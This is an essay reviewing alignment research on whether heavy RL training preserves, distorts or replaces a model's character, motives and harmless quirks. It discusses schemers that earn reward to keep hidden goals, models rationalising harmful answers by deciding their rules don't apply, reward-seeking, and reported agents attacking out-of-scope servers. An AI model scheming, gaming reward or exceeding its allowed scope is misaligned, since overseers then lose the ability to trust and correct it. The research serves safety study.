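Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one end of their range of views, the model resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims of its own. On this view, post-training might add simple machinery, such as a filter for sexual content, without giving it goals. At the other end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

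An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to use. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A company then trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob when asked about the Olympics. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads people even though neither character is dishonest.

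Another human-like character could also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. Or the model could be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, even though the Assistant has no such plan.

A habit that survives heavy training means something different under each of these views. If the model is an operating system, a lasting fondness for goblins suggests that much of the Assistant has survived too. If it is a router, the habit could vanish when training favours another character and return when the first character returns. If it is a shoggoth, the habit is part of a performance and is little evidence about the goals behind that performance.

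### How training could distort the character

In AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress, a company successfully trains a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, then trains it on long tasks where strict honesty sometimes gets in the way. The later training gradually distorts the model's understanding of honesty, and it comes to interpret honesty more loosely, for example by deciding that a convenient turn of phrase isn't a lie.

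The model also learns to gather information and resources, at first because they make it more helpful. Reasoning through this each time uses computation and occasionally hinders the model, so training gradually removes that reasoning, and the model then pursues information and resources for their own sake. Heavier training continues this process until the original character is unrecognisable.

This strips away a line of reasoning that puts the model at a disadvantage during training, but a fondness for goblins that never appears during training creates no such disadvantage. The model also gains new dispositions, including curiosity and a drive for power, which it could carry into situations where they serve no task.

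*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion to the scenario, treats this as one possibility among many. A heavily trained AI might follow its written rules, its developers' intentions or a distorted version of either. It might seek reward, or things that only happened to accompany reward in training. It might also have some "other" goal, perhaps because of pretraining. Or it could have several goals and balance them or switch between them depending on the situation. Kokotajlo notes that most possible goals are in the "other" category, but that for most specific ones it is hard to explain why training would produce them.

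He expects the Assistant to continue as the same character while becoming less and less like anything in the pretraining text, rather than a separate alien mind taking over. His view is closer to that of Marks and colleagues than it first appears, because in their comparison with vertebrate limbs, an inherited structure can also change greatly.

In a recent small-scale experiment, RL loosened a model's rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, character training on a constitution with five rules, including one against causing harm. They then used RL to reward answers to harmful requests, but only requests rewritten as maths problems. Without the character training, the rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% after the same number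 of steps and had roughly caught up after 120.

In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that their rules didn't apply. One dismissed a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". After the same RL, the model without character training reasoned this way in 34% of its harmful answers. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a Gemma 4 model on documents about a charter, then used RL to teach it a preference for a competing option. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the competing option.

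These models retained their rules, but the rules no longer controlled their behavior. The results support AI 2027's account of what happens to a disposition that lowers reward, but they don't show that training also wears away dispositions that don't lower it.

### Growing beyond the pretraining text

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model but expects it to fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Pretraining text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so a model would have to extrapolate from less capable characters. RL on mathematics and programming would guide that extrapolation, and such training is very different from how people learn and reflect. The essay concludes that the character would not grow into what a wiser human would become.

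One commenter replies that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another expects that the motives and quirks that post-training has strengthened will mostly persist, because a model wouldn't suddenly switch at some level of ability to predicting how a superintelligence behaves.

Even if the essay is right about values, it doesn't follow that quirks disappear. Unusual training seems more likely to produce an unusual character than a plain one. For example, a model might develop such a strong drive to write code that it keeps looking for things to program when nobody has asked.

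### Arbitrary goals would also be quirks

A more radical argument is that heavy training replaces one agent with another. It assumes a model capable enough to understand that it is in training. Whatever its goal, the model will try to earn high reward, because training would otherwise change it and the goal would go unmet. A model with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of human happiness therefore behave identically in training, so the reward can't favour either goal.

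So far, this only makes the goals reward-neutral, which does not push a model away from the goal it already has. As in Oh and colleagues' analysis of styles, a KL penalty should preserve the balance between two equally successful alternatives. Without the penalty, training in the toy model favours whichever is more common, and neither result makes the final goal random.

The argument therefore also requires that gradient descent keep finding more capable agents built from different parts of the network. Gradient descent might keep the old agent's problem-solving machinery but lose the goals that machinery served. The new agent would then have whatever goals its own parts happened to produce.

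The evidence for this step is that small networks can replace memorised sums with a general method. But that replacement depended on strong weight decay, and the networks only added numbers, so they had no goals to lose. The new agent could also inherit the old goals if it reused the parts of the network that represent them.

If the argument is right, heavy training would replace old quirks with new ones rather than eliminate quirks, because an arbitrary goal is itself a trait that does not serve the task.

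A model that comments on a bug has to call it something, however heavily it has been trained. It might use "bug" because that is the usual word in pretraining text, but this reason disappears if later training has erased the influence of pretraining. The model will use plain words reliably only if something in training favours them, such as a reviewer who marks down odd words or a penalty for moving away from a model that already writes plainly.

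### Which motives a model tries first

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* distinguishes between what a model tries during RL and why it tries it. A model that is kind and one that only pretends to be kind can earn the same reward, so the essay argues that developers should influence which motives accompany successful attempts.

This could matter most early in training. In the toy model, if two motives are equally successful, the one that starts out more common gains ground mainly while the model being trained still fails often. Changing the balance later would require another kind of training.

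Some experiments fit this view. For example, changing the prompts used in RL can alter how a model behaves elsewhere, even when its behaviour on the training tasks stays the same. The essay acknowledges that no result cleanly separates the effect of motives from the effect of actions. A model might also learn to describe its motives as good while something else drives its behaviour, in which case developers would be steering only the description. The essay argues that RL puts less pressure on the model to work around this kind of steering, because the steering doesn't block any route to high reward.

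Steven Byrnes considers a different kind of system in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He imagines a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, with one process that learns facts and another that adjusts desires to match reward. In such a system, a useless desire really could wear away. Suppose the AI values each goblin comment as if it were worth 0.5 extra reward, when it is actually worth nothing. If each experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the truth, the remaining error after n experiences is

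0.5 × 0.9ⁿ.

After 44 experiences, less than 1% of the original desire remains. This is the clearest mechanism in the debate for removing a trait just because it is useless.

Heavier training would remove a desire only if the AI acts on it and learns that doing so brings no reward. Byrnes wants to visit Paris but has never been, so he has had no experience there that could correct that wish. An AI could also avoid experiences that would change it, much as he avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them. And if two kinds of comment end up with the same estimated value, the AI still has to choose one, so a habit could continue after the desire behind it is gone.

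Current language models don't clearly have a separate store of desires for training to correct. Byrnes himself says the line between desires and behaviour is fuzzy in the RL used on chatbots, although it would be clear in the system he imagines.

Byrnes does not recommend removing every unrewarded desire, because the more closely an AI's desires match its reward, the more it will exploit mistakes in that reward, for instance by forcing people to give it good feedback. But stopping the removal early leaves desires that depend on the order of learning and perhaps on the random seed, as well as concepts such as "human flourishing" that might extend strangely to new situations. A commenter objects that Claude already reasons well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes doubts these cases are unfamiliar enough, because the internet is full of science fiction.

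### When several motives earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, starts from the principle that a motive gains influence over a model to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that motive. To predict which motives will gain influence, a researcher works out what each one would make the model do and how training would respond.

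Several different motives can do equally well by this standard. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected by training. A *schemer* wants something later, such as paperclips, and earns reward to keep its influence after training. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests in programming tasks and pleasing the user in conversation, that together earn full reward. All three could produce the same software repairs.

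When motives tie, the outcome therefore depends on how likely each was to begin with, and the usual considerations point in different directions. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motive covers every task. The number of possible goals favours schemers, since almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming. Speed favours kludges, which need less reasoning. A kludge can include rote habits, so it can easily include goblins.

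The essay expects the influence of pretraining to fade under stronger selection. This makes sense for motives that earn different rewards but not for exact ties. Suppose pretraining makes one motive 1,000 times as likely as another, but the second earns 0.01 more reward. Under the replicator equation, the odds shift by a factor of e^(0.01t), so the two become equally likely at

t = ln(1,000)/0.01 ≈ 691.

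This is equivalent to training to the optimum with a KL penalty of about 0.0014. Heavier training makes small differences in reward decisive, but if the two motives earn the same reward, any amount of selection by itself leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1.

The essay also suggests that unused tendencies might fade, which is similar to the idea that heavy training removes useless traits. A schemer that does nothing except earn reward throughout training could lose its original goal and become a reward-seeker. The experiments on unexercised behaviours suggest that this is possible but not reliable, because untrained behaviours often survived RL and weight decay was usually too slow to remove them.

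Selection also continues after a training run, when developers test the model and decide whether to release it or train it again. A habit of mentioning goblins may not lower the model's reward during RL but may still lead developers to retrain it. This selection only affects traits that people notice, so it could remove harmless but conspicuous words and leave hidden motives in place.

A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), says that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives. An AI could think about a quirk and decide to keep it, or pick up new ones from other AIs after release. Neither outcome would depend on how much reward the quirk earned in training.

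### What each position predicts

The table applies these positions to three kinds of trait. Some entries are inferences, because the original arguments concern goals more than habits.

| Position | Reward-neutral trait | Costly trait | Accidentally rewarded trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character continues | Mostly stays, unless training favours a different character | Weakens where training penalises it | Grows, along with traits that people associate with it |
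| Training distorts the character | May stay for a while, as new quirks appear | Loses control of behaviour, perhaps through excuses | Can become a goal in its own right |
| A new agent replaces the old one | Old quirks may vanish, but arbitrary new ones replace them | Disappears in training but could return elsewhere | Appears in training whatever the agent's real goal |
| Early motives decide | The variant that is common early tends to win | Shrinks if the model tries better alternatives | Grows, with wider effects that depend on the motive behind it |
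| Desires come to match reward (Byrnes) | The desire fades if the AI acts on it, and otherwise stays | The desire fades faster | The desire grows and may lead to exploitation of the reward |
| Reward selects motives | Initial likelihood decides, though unused traits may waste away | Shrinks, but slowly if it was very likely at the start | Grows |

The positions largely agree about traits that are costly or accidentally rewarded. OpenAI's goblins were accidentally rewarded, so their spread doesn't help decide between the positions. Neutral traits are more informative, because only Byrnes's position gives a general reason for a useless trait to fade while the model is still using it.

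### Evidence from late 2026

Khursheed and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this with two preferences. Under their constitution, the model was to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, and to be pro-America. Before character training, the model rarely chose the preferred cheeses or favoured American companies over foreign ones. Afterwards it almost always did both.

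The cheese preference mostly survived later RL. The pro-America preference often weakened, even in runs that continued to reward it, and whether or not the reward opposed the constitution.

That such an arbitrary preference survived is evidence against a general tendency to strip away useless traits, at least in runs of this length. The other preference weakened, so training can erode a trait even when nobody meant to train against it. Both started near 100%, so the toy model's bias toward common variants can't explain the difference. The judge scoring helpfulness may have scored even-handed answers higher, which would have slightly penalised a national bias. The bias may also have shared more weights with the behaviour that RL was changing.

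The experiment used one fairly small model and trained it with LoRA, so it is weak evidence about RL on the scale of pretraining. But it did show that a trait can survive outside the tasks that penalise it. After RL that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original model on written tasks that looked quite different from the programming ones. This is consistent with both a kludge of motives that apply in different situations and a character that training has only partly changed.

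Larger models show signs of both distortion and selection. Khursheed and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, although they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. The researchers suggest that RL that rewards breaking rules could be one cause, but the incidents alone can't establish that. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) judges that misaligned behaviour in current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

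Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that heavy RL might also entrench existing traits. If it does, the traits a model has at the start of a run could matter more as runs get longer.

Long RL runs can also add quirks, such as the jargon that Claude Fable 5 sometimes used during training but not when it wrote to people.
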